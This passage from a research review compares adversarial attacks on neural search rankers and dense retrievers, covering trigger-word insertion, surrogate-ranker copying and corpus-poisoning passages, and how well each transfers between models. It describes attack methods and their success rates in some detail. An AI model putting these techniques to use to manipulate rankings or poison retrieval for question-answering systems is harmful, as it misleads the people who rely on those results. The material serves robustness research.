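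Each sentence in the training data had to include at least five key terms from the query and the top documents, or close equivalents. It could not answer the query or repeat it in full. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", CRAFT added a sentence about filling out income tax returns, and the document rose from 72nd to 4th.

Bigdeli and colleagues say the trained model needs no further access to the ranker. In their tests, though, the ranker scores every candidate sentence in every position, and they keep the highest-ranked version. An attacker without access to MiniLM could not make that choice, so CRAFT's results on MiniLM apply to an attacker who can query it freely.

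The study also retested an older method, *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024). EMPRA takes the vector of a sentence in the document, moves it in small steps towards the vector of the query or of text from the top-ranked document, and turns the result back into words. It uses a separate ranker only to help choose which sentence to insert and where.

The table gives top-ten rates on TREC 2019 for documents at ranks 51 to 100, with retention in brackets. The CRAFT figures are for the stronger of its two versions.

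| Ranker | Brittle-BERT | EMPRA | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 42.1% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 36.9% (0.88) | 68.5% (0.87) | 72.3% (0.91) |
| ELECTRA | 48.3% (1.15) | 75.1% (0.95) | 76.2% (0.96) |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 16.8% (0.40) | 49.9% (0.63) | 53.7% (0.68) |
| RankZephyr | 3.7% (0.09) | 32.1% (0.41) | 41.1% (0.52) |

On the cross-encoders, sentences carry over no better than tokens. They carry over better on the other two models, especially RankZephyr, where CRAFT keeps about half of its success and Brittle-BERT less than a tenth. Two other methods in the study that add or rewrite whole sentences keep 0.36 and 0.48 of their success on RankZephyr. Brittle-BERT's lower starting rate does not seem to explain the gap. On the MS MARCO queries, the sentences from Chen and colleagues' method put only 32.1% of documents in the top ten on MiniLM, but still 9.6% on RankZephyr.

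These results are weak evidence that the rankers share a flaw. A passage about income tax with an added sentence about filling out a return does look slightly more relevant to someone who wants to know how to fill one out, and a good ranker might reasonably move it up a little. The added sentences are also both fluent and full of query-related words, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of those words. A simple check is to paste the query itself at the start of the document. Chen and colleagues did this on MiniLM and put 86.9% of documents from ranks 51 to 100 in the top ten, more than with Brittle-BERT in any of their tests. The 2026 study does not report this test, so it does not show whether CRAFT does better on RankZephyr than repeating the query.

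It is also unclear how much CRAFT's success on other rankers depends on its training with MiniLM's feedback. The last stage of that training raised the top-ten rate on MiniLM from 66.0% to 79.5%, but the study does not report results on the other rankers without that stage.

### Searching on a copy of a hidden ranker

Brittle-BERT needs gradients, which an attacker cannot get from a ranker that returns only a list of results. Liu and colleagues therefore train a copy of the ranker. They send queries to the hidden ranker, pair higher-ranked passages with lower-ranked ones from each list it returns, and train a BERT cross-encoder to put each pair in the same order. This requires neither the hidden ranker's scores nor human judgments of its results.

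To copy MiniLM, they used about 400 pairs for each of 6,980 queries, roughly 2.7 million in total. They started from a BERT ranker trained on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, because an attacker may not have the hidden ranker's training data.

On the 43 TREC 2019 queries with human relevance labels, the copy's top ten shared 77.0% of its passages with MiniLM's. Much of this overlap is not evidence of imitation, because any two good rankers agree on many passages. A copy that Liu and colleagues trained on the rankings of BERT-large, a different cross-encoder, shared 68.4% with MiniLM, so copying MiniLM itself added less than nine points.

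PAT then searches for a trigger on the copy, one token at a time. At each step it looks for the token that gives the partial trigger $t$ the highest value of

$$s(q,t)+\lambda_1\log P(t)+\lambda_2\,f(d,t)$$

where $s(q,t)$ is the copy's relevance score for the trigger and $P(t)$ is the probability a language model assigns to it. The last term, $f(d,t)$, is BERT's estimate of the probability that the trigger is a natural continuation of the document. The second and third terms make the trigger harder to notice, and they also rule out many of the strings that would promote a document most. PAT favours words that the copy associates with the query, or that appear in passages it ranks highly.

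Liu and colleagues added six-word triggers to the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 TREC 2019 queries. On the copy, 96.0% of the passages rose and 25.8% reached the top 100. On MiniLM, 92.2% rose and 15.2% reached the top 100, so retention is 0.96 for rising and 0.59 for reaching the top 100. Without the two constraints on naturalness, 39.6% reached the top 100 on the copy and 33.4% on MiniLM, a retention of 0.84. The paper's introduction says that nearly 40% of such passages reach the top 100, which fits only the versions with constraints removed.

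Triggers from other source models worked less well on MiniLM than those from its own copy. Triggers from the BERT-large copy put 6.0% of passages in the top 100, compared with 15.2% from MiniLM's copy. Those from a BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO without copying anything did worse still, putting 2.4% in the top 50, compared with 10.2% from MiniLM's copy. Using the target's own copy mattered much less when the target was BERT-large, where triggers from its own copy put 21.6% of passages in the top 100 and those from MiniLM's copy put 19.4% there.

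In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also tested transfer directly, with white-box access and without copying another model. They trained a BERT cross-encoder on MS MARCO and used an older gradient method to find strings that the model scored as relevant. On that ranker, the strings raised every passage, by 658 places on average, and 13.4% of passages reached the top 100. On MiniLM, the same strings raised 76.0% of the passages, by an average of only 40 places, and none reached the top 100. A version of the method that produces more fluent strings had a smaller average rise on the BERT ranker (608 places) but a larger one on MiniLM (154). A trigger can therefore lose nearly all of its effect even between two cross-encoders trained on the same collection.

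### Why PAT failed in the retest

In the 2026 study, PAT performs far worse than in the original. Both papers report results on MiniLM for the five lowest-ranked documents and TREC 2019 queries, with triggers of about six words or tokens:

| | Rose at all | In top 50 | Mean rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 92.2% | 10.2% | +373.4 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) | 80.5% | 0.5% | +110.1 |

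The best explanation is the model that supplied the gradients. Chen and colleagues ran PAT and Brittle-BERT against MiniLM with three different source models. All three started as the same BERT-base network, but they had different amounts of access to MiniLM's rankings. The last two columns give the share of documents from ranks 51 to 100 that reached the top ten on MiniLM:

| What the source model learned from | Overlap with MiniLM's top ten | Brittle-BERT | PAT |
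|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries | 73.1% | 81.3% | 30.6% |
| MiniLM's rankings for 200 queries | 41.0% | 33.2% | 8.5% |
| Natural Questions, with no access to MiniLM | 27.3% | 43.4% | 2.7% |

PAT's success falls by more than 90% from the first row to the last. The last model agrees with MiniLM barely more than BM25 does, at 22.8%. But overlap doesn't reliably predict success for every method. Brittle-BERT did better with the Natural Questions model than with the 200-query copy, although the copy agreed with MiniLM more often.

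Bigdeli and colleagues do not say in the main text which model supplied the gradients for PAT or Brittle-BERT. Their TREC 2019 results look very similar to the last row. On MiniLM, PAT moved 3.6% of the documents from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, and Brittle-BERT moved 42.1%. The match is even closer for documents at the bottom of the list. Brittle-BERT lifted 47.6% of these into the top 50 in both studies, with mean rises of 848 places in the retest and 845 in Chen and colleagues' test.

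This is suggestive, but the two studies used different queries, and the MS MARCO results do not fit as well. If the retest did use a model like the one in the last row, Brittle-BERT should have put about 19% of documents in the top ten even if it failed on every difficult query in that test set, but it put only 12.9% there. Something else must also differ between the studies, perhaps the source model's training or the search settings. The retest is still poor evidence that PAT's original results were wrong, because PAT depends on a good copy of MiniLM and the retest probably did not use one.

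If the gradients did come from a model that had never seen MiniLM's rankings, MiniLM would be just another target in the Brittle-BERT results, and the table would omit the actual source ranker. A retention of 0.88 on DistilRoBERTa would then mean that the tokens transferred to DistilRoBERTa nearly as well as to MiniLM, but the loss between the source and either model would be unknown. A white-box search directly on MiniLM would probably have put far more than 42.1% of the documents in its top ten, since a good copy was enough to reach 81.3%, and all the retention figures would change.

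### Does a copy of one ranker work on others?

The EMPRA paper helps show what a copy learns. Bigdeli and colleagues (2024) took documents edited using two of these kinds of source model, the copy trained on 6,837 queries and the one trained on Natural Questions. They ranked the documents with ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, neither of which had supplied rankings for the copy. These are the top-ten rates for documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51 and 100. The MiniLM figures for Brittle-BERT and PAT are the same as Chen and colleagues', so they are not a second measurement.

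| Method and source model | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT, copy of MiniLM | 81.3% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Brittle-BERT, Natural Questions | 43.4% | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| PAT, copy of MiniLM | 30.6% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
| PAT, Natural Questions | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| EMPRA, copy of MiniLM | 95.6% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| EMPRA, Natural Questions | 74.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% |

Using the copy of MiniLM raises Brittle-BERT's top-ten rate by 38 points on MiniLM, 37 on ELECTRA and 33 on DistilRoBERTa. For PAT, the gains are 28, 26 and 23 points. Because the gains are not much larger on MiniLM than on the other two rankers, the copy seems to have learned mostly things that all three have in common, rather than MiniLM's peculiarities. These could include what MS MARCO queries and passages look like and what counts as relevant in that collection. The copy may also be a better source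 of triggers than the Natural Questions model simply because it ranks more accurately, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.370 on MS MARCO against 0.210.

Liu and colleagues' results on BERT-large agree with this, since a copy of MiniLM worked nearly as well there as a copy of BERT-large itself. Their results on MiniLM do not, since the copy of BERT-large did much worse than the copy of MiniLM. The two papers used different documents and measures, so this disagreement is hard to resolve. Still, a trigger from a copy of one MS MARCO cross-encoder may well work on others, even if the attacker has never queried them.

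It is unclear whether this extends beyond cross-encoders. The EMPRA paper tests no bi-encoders or LLM rerankers. The 2026 study tests both, but its gradient-found triggers probably came from a weak source model, so Brittle-BERT's 16.8% on Qwen3-Embedding and 3.7% on RankZephyr may understate how well tokens from a good copy of MiniLM could work. A good copy roughly doubled the top-ten rate on the cross-encoders, but none of the four studies tried one against an embedding model or an LLM.

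## The same added words on four neural rankers

The only study of MiniLM triggers that also tried other types of ranker did not make clear where its gradients came from. Parry and colleagues compared types of ranker more evenly by adding the same words to the same passages and scoring the results with four neural rankers: monoT5, a cross-encoder built on ELECTRA (Electra from here on), the bi-encoder TAS-B, and ColBERT.

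The added words were chosen by hand, without gradients, starting from monoT5's prompt and its two possible answers. monoT5 is therefore the source ranker only in the loose sense that the words were meant for it. The words do not depend on the query, so they are crude universal triggers. Because they were not optimised, a failure on another ranker is weak evidence of how an optimised trigger would perform there.

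The queries come from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, and each ranker reordered the top 1,000 BM25 results for every query. Parry and colleagues edited one passage at a time. They tried 21 words and phrases: five from the prompt, such as "relevant:" and "true"; seven controls, such as "bar" and "information:"; five near-synonyms of "relevant"; and four related forms, such as "relevancy" and "irrelevant". Each went in one to five times, at the start, at the end or in random places, which makes fifteen settings per word. (They also tested BM25, where none of these words helped, and passages rewritten by language models.)

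These are the mean rank changes on the 2019 queries for eight of the words, with the success rate in brackets:

| Added text | monoT5 | Electra | TAS-B | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +63.6 (78%) | +6.9 (56%) | +4.7 (50%) | +5.3 (49%) |
| information: | +57.4 (77%) | −2.1 (41%) | −1.1 (44%) | −10.3 (11%) |
| information: bar | +31.6 (70%) | −15.4 (24%) | −3.5 (41%) | −12.3 (7%) |
| true | −9.1 (22%) | +1.2 (46%) | −0.3 (42%) | +2.4 (36%) |
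| pertinent | −4.7 (41%) | +30.1 (77%) | +15.4 (56%) | −1.0 (24%) |
| significant | +11.3 (55%) | +27.1 (75%) | +10.8 (65%) | +2.0 (42%) |
| important | −5.2 (26%) | +25.6 (78%) | +4.7 (49%) | +1.7 (36%) |
| relevancy | +12.9 (54%) | +27.6 (70%) | −1.4 (47%) | +7.1 (35%) |

"relevant:" promotes passages on all four rankers, but the mean rise on Electra, TAS-B and ColBERT is only about a tenth of the rise on monoT5. Transfer looks stronger when judged by success rate, with retention of 0.72 on Electra, 0.64 on TAS-B and 0.63 on ColBERT.

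"information:" was intended as a control, but it promotes passages on monoT5 almost as well as "relevant:" does. On the other three rankers, it lowers them. Of the 21 words, "pertinent" promotes passages most on Electra, but it lowers them on monoT5, so someone testing only on monoT5 would have rejected it.

The meaning of the words explains little of this. Four phrases raise passages on average on all four rankers in both years, and two of them are "relevant: false" and "irrelevant". On monoT5, "relevant: false" raises passages more than "relevant: true" does (+47.4 against +31.1). Parry and colleagues had expected an answer placed in the passage to steer the model's own answer, but "true" lowers passages on monoT5 by 9.1 places across the benchmark. Their introductory example fits the expectation but is not typical. In it, three copies of "true" at the start of a short advertisement raise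 monoT5's probability of relevance from 0.11 to 0.46 for the query "How long do fleas live?"

Parry and colleagues also suggest that longer words can introduce the token "relevant". That fits "relevantly" and "irrelevant", but "relevancy" raises passages by 27.6 places on Electra without containing the full word "relevant". The word "relevance" doesn't contain it either, and it lowers passages by 2.3 places.

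### Every ranker at its own best setting

Each figure above comes from the setting that suited that ranker best, so the figures do not show how one fixed trigger performs on all four. The monoT5 result for "relevant:" comes from five copies at the start of the passage, while the other three results in that row come from five copies at the end. An attacker who had tuned the phrase on monoT5 would put it at the start, but the paper's comparison gives no figures for Electra, TAS-B or ColBERT with the phrase there.

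The problem affects nearly every word. This is how often each position was the one reported:

| Ranker | Start | End | Random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Electra | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| TAS-B | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| ColBERT | 2 | 10 | 9 |

monoT5 and Electra do not share a setting for any of the 21 words. monoT5 and TAS-B share one, a single "true" in a random place, which lowers passages on both.

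The table is better evidence that some words fail to transfer than that others succeed, because each ranker's result uses the best setting from fifteen attempts. A trigger carried over from another ranker with its setting unchanged would probably do worse. A fall is much more informative than a rise, since it means that even a favourable setting did not help. A fall in just one year is weaker evidence, because the reported setting is the same for both years. "information:" lowers passages on ColBERT by about ten places in both years, and it is hard to see how it could have promoted them with a setting carried over from another ranker.

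Selecting the best setting for each word also favors more copies of words that help and fewer copies of words that hurt. On TAS-B, nine of the ten words that raise passages appear five times, and ten of the eleven that lower them appear only once. All 14 words that raise passages on monoT5 also appear five times. Five was the maximum, so more copies might have raised passages further.

Because added words mostly work better at the end of a passage on the encoder models, Parry and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know which model they are targeting should put the words at the end. This seems doubtful for monoT5. Adding "relevant" five times at the end of passages consistently lowered their rank on the monoT5 models, while adding it at the start mostly raised it.

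The finding that added words work best at the end also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result for BERT cross-encoders, where tokens at the start of ClueWeb09 pages had by far the largest effect. Document length may be part of the reason, since a BERT ranker can cut off the end of a long web page but not of a short MS MARCO passage. The two studies also used different words and models, so this explanation is untested.

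Electra and TAS-B do share a setting for nine words, and for these the table gives a genuine frozen comparison. Eight of the nine move passages in the same direction on both rankers in each year. Treating Electra as the source, three of them give these results for 2019:

| Five copies at the end | Electra | TAS-B | Retention (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pertinent | +30.1 | +15.4 | 0.73 |
| significant | +27.1 | +10.8 | 0.87 |
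| important | +25.6 | +4.7 | 0.63 |

This is modest transfer from a cross-encoder to a bi-encoder. Transfer is probably weaker in the typical case, because the same setting happened to work best on both rankers for these words.

### How often the rankers agree on direction

A simple way to use all 21 words is to count how often two rankers agree on whether a word raises or lowers passages on average. Some agreement would occur by chance. In 2019, 14 of the 21 words raise passages on monoT5 and 12 do on Electra, so unrelated rankers with those totals would agree on about

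$$21\left(\frac{14}{21}\cdot\frac{12}{21}+\frac{7}{21}\cdot\frac{9}{21}\right)=11$$

words. The counts below come from the published results, with the chance level in brackets.

| Pair | Agree in 2019 | Agree in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Electra and ColBERT | 19 (10.4) | 15 (9.9) |
| Electra and TAS-B | 17 (10.4) | 17 (11.6) |
| TAS-B and ColBERT | 17 (10.5) | 13 (10.1) |
| monoT5 and Electra | 13 (11.0) | 12 (12.9) |
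| monoT5 and TAS-B | 13 (10.3) | 12 (11.8) |
| monoT5 and ColBERT | 13 (10.3) | 10 (9.7) |

The three encoder models agree with one another well above chance, but monoT5 agrees with each of them only about as often as an unrelated ranker would. Knowing that a word promotes passages on monoT5 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it promotes or demotes them on the other three.

Direction is a coarse measure, since a change of −0.3 counts as much as one of +30. Electra still agrees with TAS-B more often than with monoT5 under two other measures. In 2019, among words that moved passages by at least five places on both rankers being compared, Electra agrees with TAS-B on all five and with monoT5 on five of nine. When the measure is whether a word raised more than half of the passages, Electra agrees with TAS-B on 16 of 21 words and with monoT5 on 12.

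Part of the agreement comes from the queries and passages that all the rankers shared. For example, "false" lowers passages on Electra, TAS-B and ColBERT in 2019 and raises them on all three in 2020. Seven words change direction between the two years on TAS-B, compared with two on monoT5. Comparing Electra in one year with another ranker in the other year removes the shared queries. Electra and TAS-B then agree on 16 and 14 words, and Electra and monoT5 on 11 and 12. The gap between the two pairs is slightly smaller than it was with shared queries, but it remains.

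Parry and colleagues report a statistically significant change for every word on these four rankers, even where it is only −0.3 places. Their t-test probably treated the roughly 1,000 passages for each query as independent, so the reversals between years are a better guide to how reliable the small changes are.

### Backbone or architecture?

Electra is a cross-encoder like monoT5, but its backbone is from the BERT family of encoders, like TAS-B's, whereas monoT5 uses T5. Electra agrees with TAS-B on more words than it does with monoT5, 17 to 13 in 2019 and 17 to 12 in 2020. If the architecture decided which words work, Electra should agree more with monoT5.

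Only the words on which monoT5 and TAS-B disagree can test the difference. Electra agrees with TAS-B on six of the eight such words in 2019 and seven of the nine in 2020. If Electra were equally likely to match either model, splits at least this uneven would occur about 29% and 18% of the time. The words are also not independent, since three of the six in 2019 are "information:", "information: bar" and "information: baz". The counts favour the backbone as the explanation, but 21 words are too few to settle it.

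These results suggest that triggers don't always carry over from one cross-encoder to another. monoT5 and Electra are both cross-encoders, but words aimed at monoT5 behave quite differently on Electra. The earlier results could have suggested otherwise, since Brittle-BERT's tokens worked about equally well on MiniLM, DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA, but those rankers are all encoders trained on MS MARCO.

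Other differences could also produce this pattern. monoT5 is the only one of the four that takes a worded prompt and outputs words, and Parry and colleagues take the failure of "information:" elsewhere as a sign that the prompt's structure matters. TAS-B was trained partly to match the scores of BERT-based rankers, including cross-encoders, so that training, rather than its backbone, may explain how it responds to words like "pertinent". Separating these explanations would require testing a T5 cross-encoder without the prompt, or a TAS-B trained without other rankers' scores.

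### Four sizes of monoT5

The monoT5 in the comparison above is the base size. Parry and colleagues ran the same words on a smaller model and two larger ones, the largest with three billion parameters. All four have the same design and the same prompt. The mean rank changes for 2019, again with each model's own best setting, are:

| Added text | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
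| information: | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| information: bar | +22.1 | +31.6 | +28.2 | +21.5 |
| information: baz | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |
| important | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |
| significant | +1.9 | +11.3 | +0.4 | +5.3 |
| irrelevant | −1.4 | +30.5 | −3.8 | −7.1 |

A phrase that works very well on one model size can fail on another. Adding "information:" has its largest effect on the small model but lowers passages on the large one. Of the 21 words, 17 have effects in the same direction on the small and base models, but only 9 do on the base and 3B models in 2019, and 11 in 2020. Between the base model and Electra, the count is 13 in 2019 and 12 in 2020.

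The base and 3B monoT5 models share a T5 backbone and a prompt, but they don't agree far more often than two rankers with different backbones, which is a serious problem for explaining transfer by the backbone. The comparison with Electra also depends on which monoT5 the tester picks. In 2019, Electra agrees with the small, base, large and 3B models on 11, 13, 11 and 5 words. It agrees with TAS-B on 17, more than with any of the monoT5 models, but its 5 with the 3B model is well below what would be expected by chance. The 3B model is better seen as a separate target ranker than as a bigger copy of the base model.

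"information: baz" and "important" raise passages on the largest model by 62.1 and 42.3 places, with success rates above 70%. All three prompt phrases containing "relevant" lower passages on it, so a tester who tried only those could mistake it for robust. The large model, rather than the largest, looks somewhat more resistant, as its biggest rise in 2019 is 28.2 places, compared with more than 60 on each of the others. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) later tested the base and large sizes too, but with injected queries, keywords and whole sentences.

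"information: bar" is the most dependable phrase across the four monoT5 sizes, raising passages by 21 to 32 places in 2019. But it is among the worst phrases on Electra and the worst on ColBERT. It doesn't work on any neural ranker in the study other than monoT5, so testing it only on the four monoT5 models could wrongly suggest that it transfers. Only "significant" raises passages on all seven models in 2019, and on three of them the average rise is two places or less.

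The preference for the start of the passage also varies with model size. The start is the reported position for 16 words on the base model but for only four to six on each of the others. Position matters less, however, when a word barely changes a passage's rank. Across the four sizes, phrases raise passages by more than 20 places in 15 cases in 2019, and in 13 of those the phrase is at the start.

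### ColBERT

Near-synonyms of "relevant" have little effect on ColBERT. Parry and colleagues attribute this to its best-match scoring rule, which can leave added words out of the total. That explains why passages don't rise, but not why they fall. One copy of "information: bar" lowers passages by 12.3 places, and only 7% of passages rise, so the added words must be changing the vectors of neighbouring words enough to reduce the score.

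ColBERT's averages also mask differences between passages. Adding "relevancy" raises passages by 7.1 places on average, although only 35% of them rise. Only two of the 21 phrases, "relevant: true" and "relevant: false", raise more than half of the passages on ColBERT in 2019, compared with seven on TAS-B, eight on Electra and thirteen on monoT5.

### Effects near the top of the list

These averages cover passages from the whole list of 1,000. When Parry and colleagues split the results for five copies of "relevant" by starting rank, they found that the monoT5 models moved passages in the top 200 much less, up or down, than passages at ranks 500 to 700. A mean rise of 63.6 places may therefore come mostly from passages ranked too low for anyone to see, before or after the edit.

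They also measured the damage to the first ten results. In their worst case, every non-relevant passage carries whichever addition raises it most, and the relevant passages stay unedited. This is the share of relevant passages in the top ten before and after:

| Ranker | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.66 |
| Electra | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| TAS-B | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
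| ColBERT | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

The losses are small, at most half a passage out of ten, and they are similar on all four rankers. In 2020 ColBERT loses as much as monoT5, even though no single phrase raised passages on it by more than ten places. The mean rank change from one phrase is therefore a poor guide to changes in the top ten. The test also favors the attacker by assuming they know the best phrase for every passage on the target ranker. But the edited passages compete with one another for the same ten places, so a single edited passage could gain more than these totals suggest.

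*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of whether people notice faults in search results, includes one such case. For the query "Tylenol", the researchers added "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and snippet of a Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, and the page rose from 17th place into monoT5's top five. The query word "Tylenol" may well have caused most of the rise, but the study does not describe a version without it.

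## Transfer between dense retrievers

Parry and colleagues tested their added words on only one single-vector retriever, TAS-B, and nobody had optimised those words for it. A gradient search on a bi-encoder can find much stronger triggers, but they may well transfer worse. A universal trigger for a bi-encoder has to move the document's one vector close to many query vectors at once, and another model may place the same queries and edited document quite differently.

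### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every vector has two dimensions and length one, so that an angle describes it and the score is the cosine of the angle between query and document. On model A, three queries lie at 20°, 40° and 60°, and a document needs a score of 0.9 to reach the top ten for any of them. A search on model A finds a trigger that moves an unrelated document to 40°. Models B, C and D are three possible targets for the same text:

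| Model | Queries | Edited document | Scores | Top tens reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 20°, 40°, 60° | 40° | 0.94, 1.00, 0.94 | 3 |
| B | 200°, 220°, 240° | 220° | 0.94, 1.00, 0.94 | 3 |
| C | 200°, 220°, 240° | 300° | −0.17, 0.17, 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0°, 120°, 240° | 0° | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | 1 |

Model B rotates both the queries and the document by 180°, so the trigger works as well as before. Different coordinates alone therefore don't prevent transfer. On model C, the queries stay together but the document is no longer near them. This can happen because training teaches a retriever to place ordinary passages near the questions they answer, but doesn't ensure that two retrievers treat a string of unrelated tokens the same way. On model D, the queries are too far apart for any universal trigger. A document's scores for three evenly spaced queries always add up to zero, so even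 a search for a trigger on D itself would fail.

Some real retrievers resemble model D. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) developed GASLITE, a gradient search that aims a trigger at the average of the target query vectors. They also calculated the results of a perfect search, which would put the document's vector exactly on that average. With MS MARCO queries sorted into 100 groups and one ideal vector per group, at least one vector would reach the top ten for 96% of new queries on Contriever and 47% on E5, but only 1.3% on MiniLM (the bi-encoder, not the cross-encoder of the same name). GASLITE's actual text reached 0.9% on MiniLM, so a better search would have gained little.

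Ben-Tov and Sharif link the difference between E5 and MiniLM to how widely each model spreads its vectors. On E5, even random texts have high cosine similarity, so one vector can be close to many queries. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports the same pattern across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91 between average similarity and attack success.

### Passages made for one retriever and tried on another

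Most transfer experiments on bi-encoders involve corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages to a collection instead of editing existing ones. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) group training queries and make one 50-token passage for each group. They start from a random passage and replace tokens one at a time, using HotFlip's gradient estimate to bring the passage's vector closer to those of the group's queries. The attack succeeds on a new query if at least one added passage appears in the top 20.

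Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran this method and tried the passages on every pair of seven retrievers. The 2026 robustness study did the same with eight, six of them built on large language models. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, made a single passage that should appear in the top five only when a query contains a chosen word, such as "xbox". (They call this word the trigger, although it is in the query and not in the document.)

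| Study | Source → target | Passages added | Success on source | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever → Contriever-MS | probably 50 | 99% | under 0.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | between model families | probably 50 | 19–99% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | all pairs of seven | 10 or 50 | 12–99% (five models, 50 passages) | mostly 0.0% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Contriever → Contriever-MS | 1 | 89–100% | 16% |
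| Chaudhari and colleagues | Contriever → DPR, ANCE | 1 | 89–100% | 0% |
| *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* | all pairs of eight | 50 | 0–99.5% | under 1% |

The source rates for the first three rows are for Natural Questions (NQ).

Direct attacks on these targets usually succeed. Fifty passages made for Contriever-MS succeeded on 81% of NQ queries in the original paper and 96% when Li and colleagues reran the code. Chaudhari and colleagues' direct attacks, averaged over three words, succeeded 68% of the time on Contriever-MS and 57% on DPR. By comparison, the passage transferred from Contriever did about a quarter as well on Contriever-MS and failed completely on DPR. A commercial model with secret weights can be vulnerable too. In *TROPT* (2026), ten passages optimised directly against E5 or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small succeeded on 72% to 76% of new queries about Harry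 Potter.

Many of the 2026 study's 56 pairs of different models provide little evidence about transfer, because the attacks barely worked on the source model. Passages made for GTE never succeeded on GTE, and those made for Qwen3-Embedding-8B succeeded on only 0.3% of MS MARCO queries. Attacks succeeded on the source often enough to test transfer only for Contriever-MS (89% to 99.5%) and, on the HotpotQA dataset, for BGE-M3 (55%) and Linq (44%). In these cases, success rates on the target models were below 1%, so retention was at most about 0.02.

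Contriever-MS also differs from the other seven models because it scores documents by the dot product instead of cosine similarity. For a given positive cosine, the dot product increases with vector length. Li and colleagues found that passages optimised for the original Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. A vector five times as long can get the same score with a cosine one fifth as large, but this advantage disappears on a model that ignores length. Length can't explain all the failures, though, because Li and colleagues used the dot product for all seven of their retrievers and still found almost no transfer.

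Some passages may fail simply because their tokens turn into different ones when a model reads the finished text. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this often happens with Zhong and colleagues' method. In attacks on single queries, that method reached E5's top ten only 35% of the time, while GASLITE, which discards such strings, always did.

In one case, a passage appears to have transferred to an undisclosed retriever. Chaudhari and colleagues made the passage using Contriever and added it to NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, a program that answers questions from a user's files, where it ranked first for a query about Xbox. But the retriever might resemble Contriever, and the default collection was small.

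### Shared backbones and shared training

Contriever-MS is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, but results for this pair range from almost no transfer to 16%. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found some transfer between them, between two retrievers built on MPNet, and between E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5. Transfer between other models was generally weak. Starting from the same weights therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

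The number of queries that a trigger has to serve may explain part of the disagreement. Zhong et al. and Li et al. targeted the whole range of NQ queries, while Chaudhari et al. targeted queries that share a word. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried single queries, queries about one subject and queries of every kind, and found weaker transfer for the broader sets. But the broad triggers were also weaker on the source retriever. On E5, ten passages succeeded on 70% of queries about one subject, while 100 passages succeeded on only 9.5% of general MS MARCO queries.

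Triggers for a single query transfer much better in some cases. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put ten optimised tokens in front of a fixed text of about 60 words and counted how often the text ranked in the top five results on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. It never did without them. They searched for the tokens by trial and error, using only the vectors a model returned, and tested them on eight embedding models.

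Tokens found on one Qwen model worked well on the other Qwen models, but those found on the smallest, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Tokens found on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across targets, and more than 60% of the time on every model except Contriever-MS. Chang and colleagues do not establish why transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. One possibility is that the tokens found on OpenAI's model are more closely related to the query, which would raise a document's score in almost any retriever.

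A shared backbone does not seem to be enough for transfer, though the Qwen results could suggest that it is. ReasonEmbed, judging by its full name, is built on the 8B version of Qwen3, as is Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the 2026 robustness study, passages made for ReasonEmbed succeeded on 24% of HotpotQA queries on ReasonEmbed but on under 1% on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The Qwen embedding models that Chang and colleagues used come from one developer and probably share much of their retrieval training as well. But the two studies differ in how many queries each trigger had to work for, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the training.

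No experiment here isolates the effect of shared training data. However, Contriever-MS, ANCE and TAS-B were all trained on MS MARCO, and Li and colleagues found little or no transfer among them, so training on the same collection is evidently not enough for broad triggers to transfer.

Optimising against several models at once may work better than choosing one source model similar to the target. *Confundo* (2026) describes a language model trained to write texts that retrievers will select and that will mislead a question-answering system. Training it against one embedding model mainly helped on systems using that model, while training it against three also raised success on systems with other retrievers.

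### Transfer to new datasets

The result is very different when the retriever stays the same and the dataset changes. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages optimised for Contriever on NQ and added them to eight other collections. The passages succeeded on 95% of MS MARCO queries, 94% of FiQA queries and all HotpotQA queries. The lowest rate was 70%, on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. Chaudhari and colleagues made a single passage using MS MARCO queries, and it reached the top five for every NQ query they tested.

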